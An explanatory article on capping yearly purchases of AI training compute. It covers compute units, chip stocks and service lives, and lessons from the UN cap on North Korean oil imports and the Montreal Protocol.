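# Binding caps and transaction reporting for purchases of AI training compute

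## What would be capped: chips, computing time and training runs

A cap on purchases of AI compute is a proposed way to control how fast AI develops. It would set a binding limit on how much AI computing power each country or company could acquire in a year. Anyone who sold, transferred or rented out a large quantity would have to report the deal to a committee, which would add up the reports and announce when an allowance had run out. The UN Security Council limits North Korea's oil imports in much the same way.

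"Compute" can mean either computing hardware or the amount of calculation done with it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues draw this distinction in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, where they compare the amount of calculation to the distance a car has travelled. The proposal would limit the chips a buyer may acquire and the computing time a customer may rent. It would set no limit on any single training run, the long calculation that produces an AI model, although its advocates want to prevent very large training runs.

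### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built mainly for AI work. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images on screens but also suited to the repetitive arithmetic of AI. Others are custom circuits, such as Google's TPUs. Computing power is usually measured against the H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia. One H100 is of little use for training a large model, so operators put thousands of them into data centres, buildings with the electricity, cooling and fast internal networks that let the chips work on one problem together. The largest data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public databases on AI computing, is the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. It has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion.

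In a training run, chips spend weeks or months passing a large amount of text or other data through a model, adjusting the model's internal numbers slightly at each step. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 A100s, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100.

Developers also use the same kinds of chip to answer users' questions with finished models (inference) and to run the experiments that precede a large training run. One estimate in the Transformer article puts inference at 44% of OpenAI's compute. A seller cannot tell from an order which use the buyer intends, and the buyer may change its plans later. A cap on "training compute" at the point of sale would therefore limit purchases of AI chips for any use, and it would extend well beyond the leading laboratories. Epoch AI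 estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half.

### Why regulators reach for computing power

AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people as well as chips, but computing power is easier to measure. Pistillo and colleagues point out that no developer can train a model without it, and that performance generally rises with training compute, with occasional surprising leaps. They add that a developer can estimate the amount beforehand and an outsider can check it afterwards. Cutting-edge runs also cost millions of dollars, so a rule aimed at the largest runs leaves universities and small firms alone. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds that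 a cloud company could potentially verify a customer's usage without seeing proprietary information. Other measures have become harder to use because the leading laboratories have stopped reporting details such as how many parameters (internal numbers) their models have, according to Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute. Outsiders can still estimate training compute.

A cap on purchases also depends on the small number of firms that make the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. An overseer who wanted to know how many AI chips were made this year would have few companies to ask.

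The weak point of a compute cap is the link between compute and what a model can do, which loosens as better algorithms get the same performance from less calculation. Erben and colleagues find that it has loosened further as developers spend compute on long reasoning while a model is in use and on generating artificial training data. They recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, and Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a compute figure as a filter that prompts a closer look. A purchase cap relies far more heavily on the same measure, since a filter that catches a harmless model only creates paperwork for the developer, while a cap can leave a harmless buyer without chips.

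### The units

The basic unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of numbers that the computer stores as digits plus an exponent (12.345 becomes 12345 × 10⁻³). A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to produce it. These totals run to more than twenty zeros, so people write them as powers of ten. Speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and an H100 chip peaks at about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

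That peak is for 16-bit numbers. With less precise 8-bit numbers, the same chip does about twice as many operations per second, so it has two valid peak speeds. US export rules account for this by using total processing performance (TPP), which is the peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. For the H100, 990 × 16 and 1,980 × 8 both come to roughly 16,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that administers export controls, set a threshold of 12 million TPP in a November 2026 rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 H100s, which is consistent with 16,000 TPP per chip.

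Researchers more often convert all chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would give the same performance. Figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that a count of chips alone can understate growth in computing power. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the quarter before. The computing power shipped doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the mix had shifted to more powerful chips. A cap on the number of chips would therefore give buyers a reason to order the fastest model on sale.

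No chip runs at peak speed all the time. Chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and they sit idle when something in the cluster breaks. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real workload achieves, and 40% is a common assumption for large training runs.

### From chips to FLOP

These quantities fit together in one formula:

compute produced (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

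A company with 50,000 H100s has a combined peak of 50,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, that falls to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the chips run all year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, they perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is slightly more than the best-documented estimate for the largest training run. The background to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a public forecasting question, gives 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 model, citing Epoch AI. Epoch's own summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run. *AI: AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) has since relayed a higher New York Times figure of "nearly an octillion" calculations, just under 10²⁷, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Because that figure is second-hand, it is best treated as a sign of the likely scale.

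The estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 is itself uncertain. Epoch AI also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one H100 working for one hour) and cost $490 million. At 40% utilisation, the formula converts those hours to 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would require utilisation of about 57%, or doing some of the work in 8-bit numbers. Epoch warns that its estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. In either case, the company with 50,000 H100s could repeat the run within a year. It would take about seven months based on the hours estimate, or nearly ten based on the FLOP estimate.

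### Three places to put a limit

A limit on purchases restricts the number of chips in the formula. The overseer counts H100-equivalents or TPP at each sale, which has two parties, an invoice and a delivery address. Chips bought in earlier years keep working, so a yearly limit slows the growth of a buyer's stock without shrinking it.

A customer can also use chips without buying any. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes remote access as the use of computing power in another company's data centre, typically by renting capacity. Some leading developers get most of their compute this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). By Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A limit on purchases alone would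 bind these companies but not the customers who rent from them. Once the scheme counts rentals as well, the committee has to avoid counting the same chip twice, first for the company that buys it and then for the customer who rents it.

A yearly allowance for rented computing would also have to count chip-hours, because TPP measures only capacity at a given moment. The BIS rule of November 2026 sets its threshold in TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP. By the formula, 750 H100s rented for a year produce about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten times as many chips rented for five weeks produce about the same amount but exceed the threshold tenfold.

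The remaining option is to limit the FLOP in a single training run, and most proposals for international AI agreements that set a numerical limit apply it to training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight such proposals. Four would make training runs illegal above a set total: 10²⁴ FLOP in the plan by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in that by Al Ramiah and colleagues, and 10²⁷ in those by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre. Two of the eight would cap the production of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the proposed measures into categories, none of which is a ceiling on purchases. Existing law is less strict. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP may still train it but must notify the Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. A 2023 US executive order imposed reporting duties above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

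Purchases are easier to cap than training runs because a sale leaves records, while a training run happens inside a private building on machines that do other work the rest of the time. However, the amount of hardware a buyer purchases is only loosely related to the danger the cap is meant to prevent. The table applies the formula to the same 50,000 H100s at 40% utilisation.

| Training compute | What sits at that level | Time needed with 50,000 H100s |
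|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ceiling proposed by Scher and colleagues | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act threshold; ceiling proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Threshold in the revoked US order | 8 weeks |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Grok 4, by Epoch AI's estimate | 10 months |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ceilings proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre | 19 months |

Rearranging the formula gives the purchase cap needed to enforce each ceiling on training runs. To keep a buyer who starts with no chips from completing a 10²⁷ FLOP run within a year, the cap would have to stay below about 80,000 H100s. For a 10²⁴ FLOP run, it would have to stay below about 80, which a university department might want to buy. A purchase cap can therefore substitute for a high ceiling on training runs, but using one in place of a low ceiling would mean rationing chips to thousands of buyers who have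 no plans to train a large model.

### Whether any such cap exists

No country or international body appears to have a binding yearly cap on purchases of AI compute in force at the end of 2026. The closest attempt was the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025) describes how BIS would have approved exports to most countries up to a certain limit under the rule. BIS never enforced it, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that it was formally rescinded on 19 November 2026.

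A US draft export rule of early 2026 resembled a scale of permissions more than a cap. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips would have received fast approval, while clusters of 200,000 or more would have involved direct negotiations with the US government. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. Individual export licences and chip deals between two governments may contain their own quantity limits, but these bind only the parties to the licence or deal.

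## What caps on commodities have achieved: North Korean oil and ozone-depleting gases

Evidence on how a yearly cap works in practice has to come from other goods. The UN's limit on North Korea's fuel imports is the closest in design, with a fixed yearly quantity, a duty to report every supply and a committee that keeps the total. North Korea appears to have exceeded its oil cap every year from 2018 to 2023, and the committee never declared a breach. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on gases that destroy the ozone layer, also caps quantities and relies on governments' own reports, but scientists can check those reports by sampling the air. The treaty ended almost all use of the gases it covers, and scientists detected the one large hidden violation through air samples.

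### The rules of the oil cap

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2397 (2017)* requires all UN members to stop refined petroleum products, such as diesel and kerosene, from reaching North Korea from their territory, through their nationals or on their ships. It exempts 500,000 barrels per calendar year, starting in 2018. The limit adopted three months earlier was 2 million barrels, according to MarineLink.

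The exception has conditions. Nobody linked to North Korea's weapons programmes or to sanctions evasion may take part in a sale, and the fuel must serve the livelihood of ordinary North Koreans. The supplying country must also report the sale, which sets the following procedure in motion:

1. Every thirty days, the supplying country notifies the 1718 Committee of the amount, with information about all the parties to the transaction. The Committee takes its name from the 2006 resolution that created it and consists of all fifteen members of the Security Council.
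2. The Committee publishes the running total on its website, by month and by source country.
3. The Committee's secretary alerts all UN members when the total reaches 75% of the cap (375,000 barrels) and again at 90% (450,000).
4. At 95% (475,000 barrels), the secretary tells them to stop all supplies immediately for the rest of the year.

The last step, at 95% of the cap, leaves a margin of 25,000 barrels, which is small when notices arrive only once a month. Asia News Network's *China says 91,900 barrels of oil, 18% of annual cap, supplied to North Korea in 2021* reports that China delivered 41,973 barrels in September 2021. Deliveries of that size could take the total from below 95% to well above the cap before the Committee received the next notice.

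Crude oil has a separate limit of 4 million barrels or 525,000 tons a year, with reports every 90 days. The Council gave the refined oil limit only in barrels, and the lack of a figure in tons delayed the Committee's calculations for four years.

### Barrels and tons

Only Russia and China notified the Committee of sales. *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council resolutions* (Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, 2020) says that both countries reported punctually every thirty days, but in metric tons rather than barrels. Converting weight to volume depends on the fuel. A ton of heavy residual fuel oil fills about 6.4 barrels and a ton of gasoline about 8.4. The Committee's members could not agree on a conversion rate, so the secretary could not say what percentage of the cap the sales had used.

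Whether the declared sales for 2019, 56,207 tons, called for a warning depended on the ratio used to convert tons to barrels. At 6.4 barrels per ton, they come to 72% of the cap, and no warning was due. At the resolution's ratio for crude oil, about 7.6, they come to 86%, enough for the 75% warning. At 8.4, they come to 94%, enough for two warnings and just below the level that triggers the order to halt supplies.

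Declared sales therefore stayed within the cap at any plausible rate, as Talmon and Dickmann-Peña point out. They conclude that Russia and China prolonged the dispute so that the secretary could never announce that the cap had been reached. The evidence is circumstantial but hard to explain otherwise. Neither government proposed a rate of its own, although Russian and Chinese energy companies routinely use standard industry rates. China's UN mission answered that the conversion involved "complicated technical issues". It also accused Germany, whose ambassador chaired the Committee in 2019 and 2020, of misusing the chair.

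The resolution's exception covers only sales that a government has reported, which suggests that unreported fuel falls under the general ban from the first barrel. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña nevertheless argue that, without an announcement, even smuggled fuel was not formally prohibited, so states had no duty to seize the ships carrying it. Russia maintained that exports were allowed until the secretary gave notice, and nobody on the Committee could overrule it.

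After four years the Committee adopted official rates for five kinds of fuel and a general rate for unspecified products, according to NK News' *UN declares fuel conversion rate that can help squeeze North Korean nuke program*. It then converted the earlier reports to barrels, which was possible because they gave a weight for each month and only the unit was wrong. A compute cap could have the same problem, since an H100 has different peak speeds for 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The easiest remedy is to define the unit and the conversion in the same text as the limit.

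### Fuel that nobody reported

Most of the fuel in dispute never appeared in any notice. North Korea obtained it mainly through ship-to-ship transfers, in which a North Korean tanker meets a foreign ship at sea, takes on fuel and carries it home. At Nampo, the main oil port, the tanker moors at an offshore buoy and unloads through an underwater pipeline. The Security Council had already banned ship-to-ship transfers with North Korean ships in a September 2017 resolution, so the people involved had good reason to hide them.

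Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter meant to prevent collisions. Smugglers often switch it off, but a silent ship arouses suspicion. The UN Panel of Experts, a group of eight specialists who investigated violations for the Committee, found that a tanker under UN sanctions had broadcast a false identity instead (*Note by the President of the Security Council*, 2019). From May 2018, the *Yuk Tung* used the registration number of the *Hika*, a ship then at anchor off West Africa, more than 7,000 miles away. It continued to do so even after the *Hika* had been beached for scrap in Bangladesh on 9 October. On 28 October the *Yuk Tung* took part in a transfer at sea, and flag states and commercial tracking services received no alert.

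The Panel put the illegal cargo at 57,623 barrels, worth $5.7 million. This single transfer was more than a tenth of North Korea's yearly allowance. A leading commodity trader had checked the deal, American and Singaporean banks had handled the payments, and a British firm had insured one of the ships.

Part of the difficulty was that in many fuel contracts the seller's responsibility ends once the cargo is aboard the buyer's ship. The contract names a destination, but the seller usually does not ask for proof that the fuel arrived there. "Once the product is sold, they don't really pay attention to what happens afterward," the Panel's coordinator, Hugh Griffiths, said in *UN Seeks Traders' Help Enforcing North Korea Sanctions* (Payne, 2018). He asked ten large trading firms to require documents showing where the whole cargo had gone and to forbid ships from switching off AIS. He reasoned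 that smaller firms would have to follow if all the big ones adopted these clauses. Trafigura, the only multinational trader that the Panel had named, denied any part in the smuggling and said it had added such terms. The cap itself did not require private sellers to track their goods beyond the first sale. Reports of chip sales would have the same gap if they recorded only the first buyer.

### Estimating imports by counting tankers

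The United States tried to fill the gap by watching North Korea's ports. In July 2018 it gave the Panel a list of 89 tanker arrivals between 1 January and 30 May, with each ship's deadweight tonnage, roughly the weight it can carry. It then estimated the fuel delivered:

barrels delivered = total tonnage of the arrivals × share of each tanker filled × barrels per ton

The Americans converted the tankers' known tonnage to barrels at 7.7 barrels per ton. Because they did not know how full the tankers were, they calculated three cases.

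| Assumed load | Metric tons | Barrels | Share of the yearly cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 65,783 | 506,529 | 101% |
| Half | 98,675 | 759,794 | 152% |
| 90% | 177,614 | 1,367,629 | 274% |

*Russia, China urge delay as US seeks to cut off oil to North Korea* (2018), an AFP story published in Vietnam Investment Review, gave the US figure as "at least 759,793 barrels". But that is the middle estimate, which assumes half-full tankers. The lowest estimate exceeds the cap by barely 1%, and would fall just below it if tons were converted at 7.6 barrels each instead of 7.7.

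By then Russia and China had also declared about 14,000 tons of legal sales, according to MarineLink. With those added, the total passes 500,000 barrels if the tankers were one-third full, even at the lowest conversion rate. If they were only a quarter full, the total would have been about 488,000 barrels at the American rate. The claim of a breach by the end of May therefore depended on an assumption about how full the tankers were, though a reasonable one, since a smuggler has little reason to make the voyage for a quarter of a cargo. The Americans later supplied images of three tankers that they described as fully loaded.

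By the end of 2018, it hardly mattered how full the tankers were assumed to be. The US Treasury counted at least 263 deliveries that year, which would amount to 3.78 million barrels if every ship was full, according to Hellenic Shipping News' *US warns oil shippers to avoid violating Syria, Iran sanctions*. If the ships were one third full, the total would still be about 1.26 million barrels. North Korea would have stayed within its allowance only if the tankers had arrived seven-eighths empty. An overseer can detect a large enough violation with a crude measurement, though it may take most of the year to become certain.

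### Why the Committee never found a breach

The Committee decides by consensus, under a procedure described in Security Council Report's *Fact Sheet on the 1718 Democratic People's Republic of Korea Sanctions Committee* (2018). The chair circulates a proposal, which passes if no member objects within five working days. Any member may instead place a hold on the proposal, normally for up to six months, and can extend it by three more. If members still disagree, the chair can take the matter to the Security Council, where Russia and China have a veto.

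In July 2018 the United States asked the Committee to announce that North Korea had used up its allowance and to halt all further deliveries. Russia and China placed a six-month hold on the request and asked for more facts, with Russia seeking details of every alleged transfer. At the end of the month Russia also argued that there were no grounds for stopping supplies, because the deliveries that governments had reported to the Committee had not reached the cap. By that reasoning, smuggled oil would never count toward the cap, because smugglers do not report it.

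In September the United States presented a count of 148 deliveries and more satellite images. Russia dismissed the evidence as fragmentary and the estimates as computer modelling, and asked for a full investigation by the Panel of Experts. In the summary of its early 2019 report, the Panel described North Korea as flouting the caps, but in the body it conceded that it lacked "definitive evidence" of a breach. The experts had traced individual cargoes in great detail but had no way to measure the total.

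In June 2019 the United States and 25 other countries asked for a formal ruling. Russia and China objected before the deadline, and the request failed. In an Associated Press report in The Diplomat, an unnamed diplomat put North Korea's 2018 imports at 3.5 million barrels, seven times the limit. That figure is close to the Treasury's total for full tankers, so it is better read as an upper estimate.

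The same exchange took place in later years. The UN Panel of Experts' *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2020) cites a report from 43 countries that imports had far exceeded the yearly cap by 30 May 2020. This was an estimate by those governments, which China and Russia disputed, though news coverage sometimes presents it as a UN finding. According to Talmon and Dickmann-Peña, the estimate covered 56 illicit shipments, 20 of them backed by satellite images, and came to between 600,000 and 1.6 million barrels including declared sales. For 2021, fifty countries estimated imports of at least 525,000 barrels, according to NK News' *50 countries say North Korea exceeded its annual cap on oil imports*.

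The table sets these estimates beside the sales that governments declared, converted where necessary at the resolution's ratio for crude oil.

| Year | Declared to the Committee (barrels) | Estimates by the US or groups of countries (barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 316,000 | Up to 3.78 million |
| 2019 | 428,000 | "Many times" the cap by the end of October |
| 2020 | 132,000 by the end of August | 600,000 to 1.6 million by the end of May |
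| 2021 | 91,900 | At least 525,000 |

Even the declared figures are somewhat uncertain. NK News gives an official total of just over 38,000 barrels for 2021, which is less than China's reported sales for September alone, so the total probably predates China's later notices.

NK News' *North Korea breached oil import cap, smuggling up to 1.5M barrels* (2024) reports that 55 countries counted 87 deliveries in 2023 by mid-September and estimated imports at up to 1.5 million barrels. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024) counts that as the sixth likely breach in a row. The number of complaining countries had doubled since 2019, but this made no difference because any one member can block a decision. Russia and China also defeated an American resolution in the Security Council that would have lowered the cap to 375,000 barrels, according to NK News.

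### The end of the Panel of Experts

The Committee also lost its investigators. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the yearly renewal of the Panel's mandate. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee*. The Russian delegate argued that the sanctions no longer reflected reality, that the Panel relied on biased information and poor-quality photographs, and that sanctions on North Korea, unlike others, had no end date. Several governments were then accusing Russia of buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. The American delegate said Russia cast the veto because the Panel had begun to report on Russia's own violations, and South Korea's delegate compared the veto to destroying a security camera to avoid being caught.

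The mandate ended on 30 April 2024, but the cap and the reporting duty remain in force. In October of that year, Japan, South Korea and the United States announced a Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the mandated work (Security Council Report, *Fact Sheet on the 1718 DPRK Sanctions Committee (2006)*, 2024). The team is outside the UN. It can collect and publish evidence, but under Resolution 2397 only the Committee's secretary can give the notice that obliges countries to stop deliveries.

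It is unclear how much fuel the cap kept out of North Korea, because nobody knows how much the country would have bought without it. Declared trade stayed below 500,000 barrels, and smuggling at sea surely costs more than an ordinary delivery. But the upper estimates of its fuel imports in 2018 exceed even the earlier limit of 2 million barrels. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that the sanctions as a whole had sharply cut North Korea's exports and imports. Those sanctions also ban coal, textiles and much else, so the fuel cap alone cannot explain the fall in trade.

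### How the Montreal Protocol counts

The Montreal Protocol regulates chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related gases, which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Every UN member has joined it. It began with a freeze on CFCs and a schedule of cuts. Governments later agreed to phase CFCs out completely, apart from small exempted uses, by 1996 in richer countries and 2010 in developing ones.

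The treaty limits both production and consumption. Governments cannot easily observe every factory and repair shop that uses a gas, so the treaty defines consumption by what they can count:

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 10,000 tonnes of a gas, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 counts as having consumed 7,000, whether its industry has used the gas or stored it. Recycled gas does not count as production, and neither does gas that a factory destroys or turns entirely into other chemicals. An exported tonne counts toward the buyer's consumption instead of the seller's, so no tonne counts twice. A compute cap that covered both sales and rentals would need a similar rule. The treaty also weights each gas by the damage it does to ozone relative to CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. The weight for HCFC-22, a refrigerant, is 0.055, so 1,000 tonnes of it count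 as 55. Because the treaty itself sets these weights, its members avoided the kind of dispute that arose over barrels and tons.

Each government reports its production, imports and exports to the treaty's secretariat within nine months of the end of the year. A 1997 amendment also requires governments to license imports and exports of the gases. A licence identifies the trader before the shipment moves, and officials can compare the exporting country's records with the importing country's. A discrepancy may reveal a clerical error or a diverted cargo. This comparison cannot detect gas that a factory makes secretly and sells within the same country, because neither the production nor the sale is recorded.

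### The CFC-11 that governments had not reported

Something of this kind happened in the 2010s. By the governments' reports, world production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. Old foam and refrigerators were still leaking the gas, but that source would slowly run down. Scientists could predict how quickly the concentration in the air ought to fall, because sunlight breaks CFC-11 down in the upper atmosphere at a known rate, with an average lifetime of roughly fifty years:

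yearly change in the atmospheric stock = emissions − (stock ÷ lifetime)

Instruments measure the stock of the gas in the atmosphere and its yearly change, and the gas's lifetime is known approximately, so scientists can use the equation to estimate emissions without any information from the polluter.

Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, applied this reasoning to air measurements from remote stations. The concentration of CFC-11 fell steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes (±5,000), or about a quarter. Shifts in atmospheric circulation could have produced part of the signal, and their more detailed simulations allowed for a rise up to 50% smaller. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern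 hemispheres had also widened, which suggested a new source in the north. Leaks from old products did not seem to explain the increase, and they concluded that someone was probably making new CFC-11.

In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby and colleagues (2019) narrowed down the location. They used frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where the wind regularly brings air from the Chinese mainland, and traced the polluted air back with weather models. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which explained at least 40% to 60% of the worldwide rise. Most of the increase in eastern China came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the rest of the worldwide rise because many parts of the world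 have no station close enough.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in *Blowing It* (2018) that eighteen Chinese companies had confirmed in interviews that they used CFC-11 to make foam. These interviews identified companies, which air samples could not have done, but could not have shown that the practice was large enough to alter the global atmosphere.

Atmospheric monitoring was slow, and about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first publication. It also measures emissions, and foam releases its gas over decades, so actual production may have been considerably larger than the measured tonnages. But producers could not hide from it the way a smuggler can by switching off a ship's transmitter, because CFC-11 that escapes into the air eventually reaches instruments on other continents. Computing leaves no comparable trace, so a compute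 cap would need some other measurement that does not depend on what buyers report.

### What happened after the evidence was in

Under the Montreal Protocol, the secretariat or any member can bring a suspected breach to an Implementation Committee of ten countries. The committee makes recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, the yearly assembly of all members. Members usually seek consensus, but the rules allow a two-thirds vote, and the country under examination has no veto. In 1995 the members adopted a decision on Russia's expected failure to meet the coming CFC deadline, although Russia objected.

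The parties to the Montreal Protocol did not have to go that far over CFC-11. At their November 2018 meeting, they asked governments for any relevant information and commissioned further scientific work, without naming a culprit. Emissions then fell quickly. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka et al., 2021) puts the 2019 total at about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Chinese authorities had meanwhile increased inspections of the foam industry. Publicity and domestic enforcement appear to have been enough in this case, where the Chinese government had no declared interest in protecting the factories.

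Russia's interest in the oil dispute was different. It had sold fuel to North Korea, it wanted the sanctions relaxed, and by 2024 it had been accused of buying North Korean weapons. More satellite images would probably not have changed its vote. Finding a breach required a committee that could overrule a supplier.

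## How computing power differs from oil

Fuel is used up when it is burned, but an AI chip can compute around the clock for years. A yearly limit on fuel purchases therefore limits how much fuel a country uses that year, allowing for stored fuel, while the same limit on chips restricts only what a buyer adds to the chips it already has. This difference weakens a purchase cap more than any other. Chips also improve with each generation, are easy to transport and can work for a customer on another continent, which mostly makes a cap harder to run. However, chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, which helps the overseer.

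### How purchases add up

The number of working chips a buyer has, its stock, changes each year with purchases and retirements:

stock at the end of the year = stock at the start + purchases − retirements

If a buyer starts with nothing, buys the same number of chips every year and uses each for the same number of years, the stock grows in a straight line until the oldest chips retire. After that it stays level at a maximum:

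maximum stock = yearly purchases × service life

A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents a year would let a buyer add as much computing power each year as SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 had when it became the world's largest AI data centre in September 2024, by Epoch AI's figures. If the buyer installs its full allowance every January and each chip lasts five years, it will have 500,000 H100-equivalents in the fifth year under the same cap. At 40% utilisation, its chips can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the first year, enough for two training runs the size of the one for the company's Grok 4 model, and about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the fifth, enough for twelve. The stock stops growing in the sixth year, when each new batch starts to replace an old one.

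Durability also lowers the purchase cap needed to enforce a ceiling on training runs. A cap of about 80,000 H100s a year prevents a 10²⁷ FLOP run only in the buyer's first year. By the fifth year, the buyer can have 400,000 H100s and complete the run in about ten weeks. Preventing the run in every later year too would require a cap of about 16,000 H100s a year.

A constant cap would still slow a buyer greatly. The computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A buyer that started at 100,000 H100-equivalents a year and increased its purchases at that pace would have bought 6.4 million after five years, about thirteen times the capped buyer's stock.

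The effects of a violation also last longer. A smuggled barrel of oil is used up within months, while a chip smuggled in during the first year adds to the buyer's capacity in each of the next four. But an inspector can still find that chip in the third year. Burnt fuel leaves nothing to inspect, which is one reason the UN's experts could never measure North Korea's total fuel imports.

### How long AI chips stay in service

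The best direct evidence comes from Jean Zay, a public supercomputer in France. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) reports that Jean Zay's GPUs do intensive work for five to six years, running 85% to 94% of the time, and then lighter work for several more. The paper spreads the environmental impact of making the hardware over ten years.

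Commercial data centres show a similar pattern. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, scheduled three older Nvidia chip models for retirement seven to nine years after their launch, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule*, an investment blog. Azure may have bought some of those chips well after the launch, so individual chips could have served for less time. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025), a CNN article, reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in late 2025 that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in customers believing this.

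The lower estimates of how long GPUs last are less reliable, or they measure something other than wear. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years, but its source was an unnamed Alphabet specialist whose identity the site could not verify. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Jean Zay's record. According to National Law Review, the investor Michael Burry puts the economic life of AI chips at two to three years, while cloud companies use four to six years in their accounts. The companies also disagree with one another; in 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own.

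Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains why an owner might discard a working chip. A data centre with a fixed supply of electricity can earn several times as much by using it to run newer chips, which do more per watt. This assumes that the owner can buy as many new chips as it likes. An owner limited by a purchase cap would probably keep old chips running until they broke or their electricity cost more than their output was worth. A cap would therefore tend to lengthen the service lives of chips, which would increase the total stock an owner could build up under it.

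Chips spend only part of their lives on the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the last "frontier" model trained on it, meaning a model among the ten largest by training compute when published. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. These periods start at the design's release, so a chip bought a year later has one less year of use in frontier training.

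An older chip still contributes to training indirectly. SiliconANGLE describes a cascade in which chips are used first for training, then for answering users' questions, and by their fifth or sixth year for batch jobs that can wait. Using older chips to answer questions frees newer ones for training. The table shows how much the result of a 100,000 cap depends on the assumed service life.

| Service life | Basis | Maximum stock (H100-equivalents) | Yearly output at 40% utilisation |
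|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Low end of Burry's range | 200,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 4 years | Roughly Epoch AI's median for frontier training | 400,000 | 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 5 years | The example above | 500,000 | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 6 years | Intensive use at Jean Zay | 600,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
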